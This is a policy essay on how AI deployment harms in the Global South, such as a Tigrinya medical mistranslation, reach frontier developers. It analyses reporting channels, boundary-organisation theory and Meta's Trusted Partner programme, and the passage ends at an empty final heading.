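# How harms from AI use in the Global South reach frontier developers: flagging programmes, bug bounties, red teaming and state pressure

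## How a harm in use can reach the developer of a model

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. People use these models through the developers' own chatbots and through services that other organisations, called deployers, build on the models and run, such as a clinic's messaging line or an advice app for farmers. Sometimes a model fails because of where people use it, for example in a language it handles badly or an institution its developer didn't anticipate. The resulting harm is a deployment harm, as distinct from a danger that researchers measure in a laboratory. The people who see deployment harms are rarely the people who can change the model. A channel is any standing arrangement for getting reports from the first group to the second, such as an inbox, a bounty for outside researchers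 or a clause in a contract.

The distance between the two groups tends to be greatest in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Not everyone likes the label. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) uses it for states and institutions, and "Global Majority" for people.

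### An error in Tigrinya

Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by a panel of 40 experts, lists some errors in machine translations of medical text into Tigrinya. Smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes, and a sentence telling patients they had received intravenous antibiotics said they had received intravenous insecticides instead.

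The panel's source is *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025). They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, half of them from World Health Organization web pages and half from the discharge summaries of a Boston hospital. Native speakers graded each translation for meaning and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the grades. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in both sets of texts.

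Google Translate is a dedicated translation product rather than a frontier model, and the study tested sentences, not patients. But frontier developers' general-purpose models have trouble with Tigrinya too. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on sentences about COVID-19. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both small models, could translate out of Tigrinya but failed too often when translating into it for the researchers to count the language as supported. Failures were blank outputs, refusals, text in the wrong language or the same string repeated. A service built on a model like these might translate a patient's question well and the reply badly. GPT-5.4 did support Tigrinya, and it beat Google and Microsoft at translating the Ethiopian variety into English.

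Suppose a health charity runs a messaging service on a frontier developer's model. A clinician writes discharge instructions in English, and the model translates them into Tigrinya. A patient recovering from an infection then reads on their phone that the hospital treated them with insecticide and that they should keep swallowing it at home.

### Who can see the error and who can change it

The patient sees only the Tigrinya, while the clinician sees the English, which is correct. The charity, as deployer, may have both texts in its logs, but it needs someone who reads both languages to compare them. It can change what surrounds the model: the instructions sent with each request, the checks on the output, and whether the service offers Tigrinya.

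An intermediary organisation may also carry reports between affected people and a developer. It could be a digital-rights group, a university laboratory or a medical association. Scholars of science policy would call it a boundary organisation if it is accountable to both. An intermediary might notice the same mistake in several services, though it has no logs and controls no part of the system. The developer controls the model but may have no staff who can read reports in a language such as Tigrinya.

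Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call such arrangements AI supply chains and argue that they lack the features that let ordinary manufacturers isolate and replace a faulty part. A car maker can trace which cars have a bad batch of brakes, but a fault in one model can spread to any number of services whose operators may not know about each other. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, found in a case study that design choices by the maker of a base model carry through to the products that other firms adapt from it.

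### What a developer can do

A developer that accepts there is a problem has a range of responses, which run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Response | In the Tigrinya case | Can the deployer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the reporter | Tell the charity that the report arrived and what will happen next | Yes, towards its own patients |
| Block an output | Stop medical messages that contain the Tigrinya word for insecticide | Yes, in its own service |
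| Alter a filter or system instruction | Tell the model to follow a supplied glossary, or to leave drug names in English | Yes, in its own service |
| Change usage policy | Forbid medical translation without human review in untested languages | Only in its own terms of use |
| Add examples to post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour | Pay Tigrinya-speaking clinicians to write and rate translations | Only if the developer offers such tuning or releases the model's weights |
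| Change training data | Add a medical dictionary and health texts in Tigrinya | No |
| Withdraw a feature | Stop offering Tigrinya | Only in its own service |

The order is not fixed. Withdrawal comes last because withdrawing a large product loses revenue, but for a language with few paying users it may be one of the cheapest things a company can do, and it leaves the speakers without the product. Blocking can do harm too. A block on the word for insecticide would also stop sound advice about insecticide-treated bed nets. In a real case, OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some of Bansal and colleagues' pandemic translations.

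A deployer can often adjust the layers around a proprietary model but has almost no control over the model itself. The United Nations panel's table comparing kinds of model puts third parties' control over proprietary models at "None", which is too strong for the surrounding layers. Nigatu and colleagues tested two workarounds open to someone in the charity's position: having a second AI model reword the English before translation, and translating through Arabic, a related language with far more data. Each removed some errors and introduced others, but neither removed the insecticide. The researchers attribute this to the translator having no Tigrinya vocabulary for the medical term. They suggest compiling a dictionary of translated medical terms and adding it to the training data, which only the system's owner can change.

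The charity could also switch suppliers. Google scored highest for most languages in the Bansal study, but GPT-5.4 did best for translation into Kinyarwanda and Burmese, so a deployer might sensibly use different systems for different languages. But Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move.

The same paper sorts remedies by what they do for the person harmed: recourse halts the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention stops it from happening. A block is recourse, and better training data is repair or prevention. Nothing in the table is reparation, so a developer could take every step listed there and still owe the patient compensation.

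### Six steps, and where a report gets lost

A report has to pass through several people before any of these responses can happen for the right reason. The process can be divided into six steps: notice, delivery, triage, generalisation, change and answer.

Somebody has to notice the harm. Absurd errors are easier to notice, since a patient who reads "insecticide" may well ask about it. Other errors read naturally. In the same study, "strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing", and a patient with a broken leg has no reason to suspect that the software got this wrong. Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, so reports that start with patients will probably over-represent the strange mistakes and miss many of the worst.

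A report of the harm must then reach the model's developer. The patient shows the message to a nurse, the nurse rings the charity, and the charity needs someone at the developer to write to. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, found no mechanisms even for communicating such harms to the model's provider, including where users had already complained to the application's developer. A local office may not help. Anthony and colleagues describe people in the Global South who try to reach a multinational and find regional representatives with commercial or tactical jobs, while the teams responsible for trustworthy AI sit at headquarters, often in the United States. Anyone can read a conference paper or a UN report about the harm, but publication alone does not bring it to the attention of the engineers who maintain the model.

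At the triage step, someone at the developer ranks the report against the others received. For a report involving Tigrinya, that person needs a translator, preferably one with medical training. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) notes that evaluating translations has traditionally required a bilingual expert for every pair of languages, which does not scale. A busy engineer might check the model's test scores instead, but those can mislead. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 models on machine-translated medical questions and on versions that experts had reviewed. After an adjustment for English, the scores differed by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. A machine-translated test could therefore make a serious complaint look unfounded, or an unfounded one look serious.

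Generalisation means tracing one bad output to a class of failures. It may be the easiest step to skip, because a developer can fix the word "antibiotic", close the ticket and leave the rest as it was. In the same Tigrinya tests, the system turned "fever" into "coughing" and "diarrhoea" into "vomiting". In Amharic, it turned "seizure" into "erosion" and a blood count into blood pressure. The charity has found a gap in the system's medical vocabulary, which a single screenshot doesn't show. With a general-purpose model, the same request can also produce different wording each time, so the developer may fail to reproduce the error.

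Change means that the developer alters something, though the alteration may not last. Bansal and colleagues tested Microsoft's translator on the same sentences in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The quality of its translations from English fell for almost every language in 2025 and recovered for nearly all of them in 2026, but Somali and Tagalog dropped sharply that year. A charity that confirmed a fix one year would have to check it again the next.

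The last step is the company's answer to the reporter. Answering takes little effort, but a company can easily leave it out. Without an answer, the charity does not know whether to switch Tigrinya on again, or which patients received bad instructions and need a call. It also has less reason to report the next problem.

### Why more reports are lost in the Global South

All of these losses can also occur in rich countries. The medical translation study just mentioned cites earlier work on hospital discharge instructions, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically serious errors in Haitian Creole. Anthony and colleagues expect many of the harms they describe to occur among marginalised communities in Europe and North America too. But several conditions that make a loss more likely tend to occur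 together in the Global South.

Language is the most obvious barrier. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers build and test for a small fraction of them. The United Nations panel adds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Unsafe outputs are therefore more frequent in places where fewer of the developer's staff could read a complaint about them.

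Governments in the Global South also have less bargaining power. European Union law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, whereas the panel cites a UN trade and development estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, told the UN's dialogue on AI governance that many countries run imported systems with no local capacity to audit them. It asked for mandatory disclosure of failure rates by language and gender, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. A government that has the capacity may still hold back for fear of driving away investment.

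Customers in small markets also have less influence over developers. A charity serving Tigrinya speakers cannot press the company that supplies its model as a large corporate customer can. Market size varies a great deal within the Global South, however. No large technology company ignores India or Indonesia, so a harm in Hindi is much more likely to reach the developer than one in Tigrinya.

A lack of records also makes harms hard to report and even harder to count. The Global South has fewer digitised records of the traditional kinds, such as census and tax data. The insecticide study, for example, was meant to show what happens when a doctor's instructions reach a Tigrinya speaker, but the only clinical text the researchers could get came from Boston.

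### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo, who works on international engagement at the think tank Research ICT Africa, thinks the trouble begins earlier, with what the field counts as a safety problem. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks concern what a system can do, such as deceive its evaluators or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise once the system is in use, from how it interacts with the institutions that use it and the society around them. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, welfare systems with no route of appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. A model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause such harms.

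Orembo extends the argument to remedies, saying that a transparency report or voluntary commitment works where courts, data protection authorities and a capable press can turn disclosure into consequences, but may change nothing where those institutions are weak. Orembo wants African institutions that produce their own safety evidence, including a regional safety institute under the African Union.

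One reply is that frontier risks also threaten these countries, perhaps more than others. The United Nations panel judged the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to absorb and limit the damage. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks threatens Nairobi as much as London, and Nairobi may have fewer people to repair the networks. Orembo accepts this and calls the frontier concerns "legitimate". The disagreement is over where attention and money should go, and a developer with a fixed safety budget does have to choose.

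The two categories also overlap more than the argument suggests. The missing Tigrinya word is a defect in the model that a laboratory would find if it ran the right test, but it becomes dangerous when the model is deployed in a clinic where nobody checks the output. Misuse can also fall into both categories. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit. The overlap matters for reporting because a developer can repair a gap in vocabulary once it hears of one, but can do much less about a welfare office that hears no appeals, however good the reporting channel is.

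### Missing information or missing incentive

Suppose the insecticide error persists for years. The developer may not know about it, because evidence about AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings and complaints from elsewhere get no further than a regional office. In that case, the remedy is more reporting channels, clearer reports and tests in more languages. Or the developer may know, at least in outline, and have little reason to act. The weakness of AI systems in languages like Tigrinya is well known. If that is the obstacle, better reports will go unread, and the developer will act when someone with leverage asks it to, such as a large customer or a government that can close a market.

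In real cases, it is rarely clear whether a developer acted because of outside pressure or because acting had become easier. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Google's chief executive announced that the company had added more than 110 languages to Google Translate in the previous year. UN Geneva (2025) presented this as a victory for advocates of linguistic diversity after two years of negotiation behind the scenes, which suggests that pressure worked. But Google credited new AI techniques, so adding languages may just have become easier. Outsiders can also count languages more easily than they can judge the quality of translations. By 2026 at least one commercial system covered nearly every language in the Bansal study, but its translations into some of them still scored so low that they were almost useless.

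A developer may also be unaware of a problem because it has little incentive to look for it. A company that expects no revenue from Tigrinya will not hire anyone who reads it, and will then truthfully say that it was unaware of the problem. We can therefore infer little from a developer's silence before it receives a report, and more from what it does afterwards. If it receives a clear account of the error, with the sentences needed to reproduce it, and fixes it, then it probably hadn't acted earlier because it lacked information. If it does not even reply, ignorance of the error no longer explains its inaction, though the report may still have stalled with someone who had no power to act on it.

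## Boundary-organisation theory and what it predicts

Suppose the health charity takes its Tigrinya report to an organisation that has a contact at the developer and staff who read the language. The report is then more likely to reach an engineer in a usable form. But the organisation needs money and needs the developer to keep answering its messages, and either need could make it reluctant to press an unwelcome finding. Boundary-organisation theory deals with intermediaries in this position. It grew out of research on science policy, where the intermediaries worked between scientists and politicians.

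### Boundary-work and delegation

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for what scientists do to distinguish science from non-science. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, summarises the research that followed, which found that no essential method separates the two. Scientists draw the line according to circumstance and often strategically, for instance to stop frauds and pseudo-scientists from borrowing their authority.

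Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientists advising regulatory agencies, found that blurring the line between science and politics can produce better policy than strictly separating them. An agency deciding how much of a chemical is safe needs both toxicology and a view on how much risk people should bear, and it helps if toxicologists and officials can discuss both. The danger is that politicians press scientists for convenient results or pass off political choices as technical ones. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) admit in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* that people have little sense of how much blurring helps and how much does damage.

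Principal-agent theory is an economic theory of delegation. A principal who cannot do a task directly has it done by an agent, who has interests of their own. In *Between Politics and Science* (2000), the political scientist David Guston gives the everyday examples of a patient and a physician, and a customer and a greengrocer. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does, which causes two problems named after problems in insurance. Adverse selection means picking the wrong agent for lack of information. In health insurance, for example, the people most eager to buy a policy tend to be those who will cost the insurer most. Moral hazard arises after the choice, when the principal can't see what the agent is doing. For example, fire insurance gives the owner of a failing business a reason to burn it down.

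Insurers respond with monitoring, such as medical examinations and fire investigators, and with incentives, such as a discount for installing sprinklers. Both cost money. Delegation also runs in chains, with a separate gap in knowledge at each link. For example, voters delegate to representatives, who delegate to government agencies, which hire contractors.

### An office that served two masters

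Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, combined the two ideas, using principal-agent theory for structure and boundary-work for detail about the daily work of people on the border between science and politics. The paper studied the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health, which run large medical research laboratories.

Guston tells the history in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. After the Second World War, the US government largely trusted scientists to be honest and assumed that basic research would lead to useful products. By the late 1970s the economy was doing badly, and Congress suspected that research was contributing too little to commercial innovation. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 moved intellectual property rights from the government to research institutions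 and their scientists. The technology transfer office, which employed lawyers and licensing experts as well as scientists, then helped researchers patent and market their inventions.

Researchers gained income, laboratory resources and contacts in industry from the resulting patents, while politicians could count the patents and royalties as evidence that public money was producing something. Scholars call something like this a boundary object because people from two different worlds can use it for their own purposes without adopting each other's. A standardised package also changes how both sides work. Guston's example is a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms.

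In the workshop report, Guston sets out three conditions that a boundary organisation meets:

1. It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardised packages.
2. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It sits at the frontier between the two worlds and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

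The third condition, which comes from principal-agent theory, is the most important. A boundary organisation is an agent with two principals, and it succeeds by pleasing both. Guston hoped that each principal would stop it from favouring the other.

A closer precedent for AI is the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and made car makers responsible for proving their products safe. Because the agency did not trust the industry's research, the institute's founders arranged for the agency and the car makers to pay equal shares, about $3 million each. The sponsors approved appointments to the board, but after that the board acted independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, a former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee chose the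 research and another reviewed the results, and the institute published the reviewers' critique alongside each study.

The workshop's account of the institute comes from an employee of the agency, in a report co-written by one of the institute's founders, so it is likely to be somewhat biased in the institute's favour. Still, it reports that in 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found the institute's research to be of high quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. As far as this account shows, neither sponsor had captured the institute, yet its work was less useful than it should have been. The car makers had also taken part under threat of a ban, which a developer whose model mistranslates "antibiotics" into Tigrinya does not face.

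### Credible, salient and legitimate

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that people on the other side of a boundary will act on information only if it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient information is relevant to a decision they face and available in time; high-quality research often fails because it arrives too late. Information is credible if they consider it technically sound, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took their interests seriously.

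These are perceptions, so one audience may accept a report that another rejects. Each has a threshold, and a high score on two does not make up for failing the third. Improving one can weaken another. Involving officials in choosing the questions makes the answers more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has biased the science. Sometimes improving one also strengthens another, as when local people contribute data that improve the result and trust it more because they took part.

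A report from the charity would be salient if it reached the developer before the release of a new model, and credible if it included the source sentences and a physician's translation. Legitimacy is harder because both the developer and the patients have to accept the process. The developer may wonder whether the charity picked the worst examples, and patients may wonder who gave permission to send their medical messages to a company abroad.

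Cash and colleagues compared two systems for forecasting El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall. In US-affiliated Pacific islands, a centre founded in 1994 linked climate modellers with local water managers and emergency officials, held regular meetings, and used local stream and rainfall data in its forecasts. It answered both to the US agency that funded it and to the local managers, who could stop working with it if the forecasts were not useful. In southern Africa, no organisation linked all the parties. An institute based in New York did some of this work but struggled as a foreign organisation, and farmers got forecasts late or could not interpret them. The comparison is only suggestive, since the islands also had closer ties to American agencies. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) claims only that efforts that build all three qualities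 at once are more likely to succeed.

### Agricultural research in developing countries

Most of the evidence for the theory came from a few rich countries. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) tested it on Alternatives to Slash and Burn, a programme of the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR), a network of research centres that serves developing countries. The programme had worked since 1994 on how people could farm at the edges of tropical forests without destroying them, at sites including the Amazon, the Congo Basin, northern Thailand, Mindanao and Sumatra.

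The researchers found that the intermediary's job depends on what people want the knowledge for. If scientists only want to understand something, the work has to be credible. If a farmer or minister has to make a decision, the work must also be salient. If several parties are in conflict, it must be legitimate as well, since each will suspect the others of rigging the evidence. One of the programme's most useful products was a one-page table of the economic, social and environmental trade-offs between land uses. National officials and an international assessment of ecosystems both used it.

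The hardest case was Sumberjaya, an upland area of Sumatra where small farmers had cleared rainforest to grow coffee. The government believed the coffee farms were damaging water supplies downstream, and police evicted farmers in the early 1990s. Later reforms offered farmers conditional rights to stay, but the farmers distrusted the government and nobody agreed on the conditions. The programme's staff worked with each party separately before bringing them together. Their research showed that farms mixing coffee with other trees could protect the watershed and earn farmers a living. This work produced a boundary object, a legally binding forestry permit.

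An independent evaluation found that the scheme made a significant contribution. The reasons for its success are less well established, because two of the study's authors worked for the centre that ran the programme and part of the evidence was a self-assessment by its researchers. But the study also found weaknesses. Formal accountability to outside donors tended to protect the donors' interests rather than those of local users, and in the most political settings there was almost no formal accountability. The work depended on the commitment and reputation of a few individuals, some of whom took personal risks, and Clark and colleagues could not say whether it would continue without them.

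In *Boundary Organizations*, O'Mahony and Bechky (2008) studied four open-source software projects that worked with firms defending proprietary software. The two groups disagreed about how to make software, but they found some common interests and set up boundary organisations to pursue them. These organisations had to settle governance, membership, ownership and control over production. The study shows that boundary organisations can work when one side is a company. But the programmers could withhold code and labour that the firms wanted, while a patient with a bad translation has nothing comparable to withhold.

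### Five predictions about reports of AI harm

None of this research is about AI, so the predictions below are inferences from it. Some are better supported than others, and the behaviour of actual channels could prove them wrong.

1. An intermediary that depends on one side for money or access drifts towards that side. This is moral hazard, because the people harmed cannot see what the intermediary leaves out of its reports. The CGIAR donors are the nearest evidence. Drift doesn't require dishonesty. A group may simply find itself raising the problems that the developer can fix cheaply. Groups that live on a developer's money and regularly publish findings that cost it revenue would count against the prediction.

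2. Channels last when they produce objects that both sides use. A set of Tigrinya medical sentences with correct translations would qualify, since the charity could run it before switching the language on and the developer could run it on every new model. A letter of complaint would not. There are two reasons for caution. The US Office of Technology Assessment wrote reports that both parties in Congress used, and Congress abolished it in 1995 anyway, largely to show that it was cutting spending. An object can also be popular because it is easy to count. Guston thought that patents captured too narrow a view of what research is for, and a tally of "reports resolved" could please a developer and its partners while the translations stayed as bad as before.

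3. The side that selects the participants shapes what they find. Cash and colleagues describe the assessments of cod stocks that preceded the collapse of the fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. The calculations used catch data from the offshore fleet, which suggested a healthy stock. There was no parallel way to include inshore fishermen, who were catching fewer fish. Similarly, a developer that recruits testers through English-speaking universities will hear less about Tigrinya, however honest the testers are.

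4. Each added link loses information. A patient reads "insecticide", a nurse reports a wrong drug name, the charity reports a translation fault, and the intermediary tells the developer about quality problems in African languages. If each of four handovers kept 80% of the useful detail, to invent a figure, about 41% would arrive. But a link can also add information. In Nebraska, county agents and water managers combined farmers' questions, local well measurements and federal modelling into maps of an aquifer that none of those groups could have made alone. The prediction therefore applies best to intermediaries that only forward messages. One that translates reports, checks them and spots a pattern across fifty of them may more than repay the loss.

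5. Without a duty to answer, reporters stop reporting. The support here is thinner. The Pacific water managers could walk away from forecasts that did not help them, which fits. But many farmers joined the CGIAR research hoping that it would bring development projects, and they stayed involved when it mostly didn't. They had researchers visiting their fields and took an interest in the findings. Someone who fills in a web form gets neither, so silence should put them off sooner.

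### When it pays to stay silent

An example with invented numbers shows how dependence could silence an honest group. Suppose a local organisation tests a developer's model under an agreement that comes up for renewal each year, and finds a fault that would be expensive to fix. If it drops the matter, it has a 90% chance of renewal. If it presses the finding, the chance falls to 60%, but it gains standing among local patients, clinicians and journalists. Suppose also that this standing is worth 20 to the organisation and continued access is worth 100.

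If the group presses, it loses (0.9 − 0.6) × 100 = 30 on average and gains 20, so it stays silent. Suppose a foundation then offers independent funding. The group would still like to keep its access but no longer needs it to survive, so access is worth only 50. The expected loss from pressing falls to 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is less than 20, so the group presses. It will do so whenever access is worth less than about 67.

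Factors other than money could also change the result. The group speaks whenever the drop in its chance of renewal, multiplied by the value of access, is smaller than the standing it gains. With access still worth 100, the group would speak if the agreement kept its chance of renewal above 70% regardless of what the group found. It would also speak if patients were organised well enough to make its local standing worth more than 30.

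How often the developer fixes problems also affects whether a group speaks up. Suppose people at home give the group credit only when the developer fixes the problem, which happens half the time. The expected gain then drops from 20 to 10, which is less than 15, so even the group with independent funding stays silent.

Drift can occur without any group changing its behaviour. Suppose a developer starts with 100 groups that always press costly findings and 100 that never do, with the same yearly renewal chances of 60% and 90% respectively. After three years, about 22 of the groups that press findings remain (0.6³ = 0.216), compared with 73 of those that don't (0.9³ = 0.729). The developer now works mostly with undemanding partners, though it may never have told anyone to keep quiet.

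The example leaves out a lot, so its numbers indicate only the direction of the pressure. Many people join such groups to prevent harm and value a fix for its own sake, which would favour speaking out. A group can also press a finding in private or pass it to a journalist.

### Kinds of capture

An intermediary is captured when it drifts towards the party it is supposed to inform or check. This can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

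| Kind | How it works | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer pays for the group's staff or projects | Several funders, or a common fund that no single company controls |
| Access | The group needs the developer's models, data or staff | Fixed terms of access and a right to publish |
| Selection | The developer chooses who takes part and whom to invite back | Selection by a third party or by the people affected |
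| Agenda | The developer decides which questions count | A way to report problems outside the stated scope |
| Reputation | The group's own prestige rests on the partnership looking successful | Outside reviews that cover failures as well |

People who doubt a boundary organisation's independence mostly point to its funding. *Reflections on the boundary of science and policy*, written by a practitioner for Southern Fried Science, begins its list of ten lessons with the conflict of interest inherent in narrow boundary organisations. But refusing payment does not make a group independent, because unpaid flaggers, such as those in Meta's Trusted Partner programme, still need someone at the company to read what they send. A group that a company pays may still speak freely if it has a firm right to publish, as some outside evaluators of frontier models do.

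Capture of the agenda is harder to spot because everyone involved may be sincere. International environmental advocates, who did much to launch the CGIAR forest programme, had already decided that the problem was deforestation caused by small farmers who slash and burn. The programme's early research contradicted this, and its staff spent years moving towards questions that mattered locally. The equivalent for AI would be a channel that accepts only reports of the dangers a developer already tracks. A mistranslated discharge note might then count as a language problem and go to a different team, or to nobody. The developer would be doing its own boundary-work by deciding what counts as a safety issue.

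An intermediary can also become less aligned with the developer and more aligned with another party. Many of the local scientists in the CGIAR programme worked for government ministries or campaigning organisations with political agendas, which cast doubt on their independence. A group that relies on its government's goodwill might exaggerate harms that embarrass a foreign company and overlook those caused by a state welfare system.

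### A company on one side and nobody in particular on the other

Some scholars doubt that the theory fits even the cases it already covers. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, an article about international relations, argues that the picture of two worlds joined by a bridge is misleading because scientists, policymakers and other interested parties do not map neatly onto international organisations. It also argues that the concept rests on weak assumptions about how the two sides produce knowledge together, and that politics is more likely to distort science than the other way round. Clark and colleagues think the usual design, in which an intermediary supplies good information to a decision-maker, is probably adequate when the parties have roughly equal political power. When power is very unequal, as it was in their cases, they think the intermediary has to deal with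 the inequality openly and support a negotiation.

These objections have more force when one principal is a company and the other is an unorganised public. Guston's third condition requires accountability to both sides. American county agents, who carry research from universities to farmers, meet it because an elected local committee helps to set their priorities and can recommend that the university hire or fire them. Tigrinya-speaking patients have no such committee. They did not appoint the intermediary, may not know that it exists and cannot dismiss it, while the developer can end the intermediary's funding or stop replying to it. On a strict reading, such an intermediary is not a boundary organisation, because the developer is its only principal, even though it wants to help the patients.

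A patients' association, a medical council, a regulator or an elected local panel could stand in for the public. The intermediary would then answer to a second body with some power over it, but this would add another link to the chain and another agent with its own interests. A medical council may care more about doctors' liability than about patients. A regulator can compel answers, but its government may want something quite different from what patients want.

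In *Between Politics and Science*, Guston notes that organisations are not unitary actors, and that an outside principal can strengthen insiders who share its aims. For example, a developer's language team may have wanted Tigrinya medical data for a year without getting the budget for it. A well-documented report from outside could help the team secure that budget, even though the patients have no power over the company as a whole.

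The criticism therefore shows that the theory does not describe most AI harm channels, but the theory can still help find their weak points. If only one side can reward or punish the intermediary, Guston's reasoning gives no grounds to expect it to keep serving both sides. The CGIAR study suggests it might do so for a while, if its staff are committed and people trust them.

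## Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Since at least 2018, Meta's Trusted Partner programme has let selected civil society organisations report dangerous Facebook and Instagram posts to Meta staff through a private channel. These reports concern what people post rather than what an AI model writes, but a channel for AI harms would work in much the same way, with local groups who know the language reporting to a distant company that can act. Both the partners and Meta have published evidence on how well the programme works, and their accounts appear at first to conflict.

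### How a report travels

In early 2023 the programme had 465 member organisations in 122 countries. They include international charities and local groups such as Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan, according to Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards*. Meta chooses the members and looks for non-profits that have experience of monitoring social media, represent marginalised groups and are free of direct government control, though it makes exceptions for companies in countries that barely allow charities to register. Its staff check each candidate against sanctions lists, lawsuits and press reports in English and local languages. Since 2022 new members have also served a trial period, with a review after three to six months. Most of these details come from Meta's written answers to Internews, a member non-profit that supports independent media, for its review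 of the programme, *Safety at Stake* (2023).

Organisations join the programme, but only named individuals can report. They take some online training and then either email a dedicated address or use a form inside the app, which requires their personal account. Meta accepts emails only from addresses on an approved list. It allowed Internews six addresses, although Internews works in about 100 countries. At the time of the review, nobody at Meta received reports emailed from any other address, and the sender got no warning. At one organisation, the only person on the list had left, and a new employee discovered this just before an election.

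Reports that reach Meta go to its Global Escalations team, which works around the clock. The team gives priority to anything that might cause imminent harm. It also considers whether the country is in crisis or near an election, and which of Meta's rules is at issue. It brings in a native speaker if the post is not in English, and a specialist if the post contains harmful misinformation. If it is unclear whether a post breaks the rules, the team may refer it to the Content Policy team, which writes them. Meta then removes or restores the content, or takes a broader step such as disabling a hashtag, and informs the partner. Meta told Internews that it used no automation to assess these reports.

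Some of Meta's rules depend on the partners. For example, Meta removes false claims and untraceable rumours if they are likely to contribute to imminent violence, and it relies on local experts to judge how likely that is. One partner described posts telling readers to go and "kiss" a named person, which in that country means to kill him. A reviewer without local knowledge would see nothing wrong. The partner explained the meaning to Meta and says the company wasn't interested.

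Meta does not pay partners for this work. Since 2021 it has given grants to roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. To qualify, a group must show "consistent engagement" with the channel. Meta says the grants support the groups' general sustainability and are not payment for a service. Still, like their access, the grants give groups a reason to stay on good terms with the company. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received such a grant, though some, including Internews, had other funding from Meta.

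The partners that filed the most reports had dedicated monitoring projects funded by bodies such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the UN Development Programme and the European Commission. Foreign aid was therefore paying for some of the moderation on a commercial platform.

### What the partners said

In 2019, Internews began complaining to Meta about slow replies. In 2021 it proposed a joint review of the programme. Meta agreed, then withdrew in 2022, and Internews went ahead without Meta.

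Internews struggled to find participants for its review because only Meta has the full list of partners, which it keeps private for their safety. Internews asked Meta to tell the partners about the review so that they could volunteer, but Meta refused, so Internews approached groups it already knew. It interviewed, surveyed or spoke informally with 24 partners, about 5% of the total, and kept them all anonymous.

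Almost all interviewees had waited more than a month for a reply at some point, and more than a third had waited several months. Almost all had also sent reports that got only an automatic receipt. In the best-documented case, Internews itself reported misinformation and incitement to violence against LGBT people on 21 June 2022. Meta replied 232 days later, on 8 February 2023, that the posts broke no rules.

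Every interviewee who had used the channel had used it at least once to report what they believed was imminent harm. One partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of Islamic State, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts did not violate its standards. It took them down only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news article about the murder. Partners in several countries described similar failures to act on false accusations against journalists and activists.

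Ukraine was the exception after the Russian invasion of February 2022, when partners there began to get answers, typically within 24 to 72 hours. During the Tigray war, partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports sent through the same channel. The scale of the danger does not explain the difference, since the estimates Internews uses put civilian deaths at around 600,000 in the Tigray war in 2021 and 2022, and about 8,000 in Ukraine by February 2023.

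Internews concludes that Meta could match the service it provided in Ukraine anywhere if it paid to do so. That may be a little optimistic, because reviewers who read Tigrinya or Amharic are probably harder to find than those who read Ukrainian or Russian. But the Tigray war began in late 2020, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so Meta had more time to find them. Meta had already received the reports from Ethiopia, so the comparison suggests that it lacked incentive there more than information.

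### Getting round the channel

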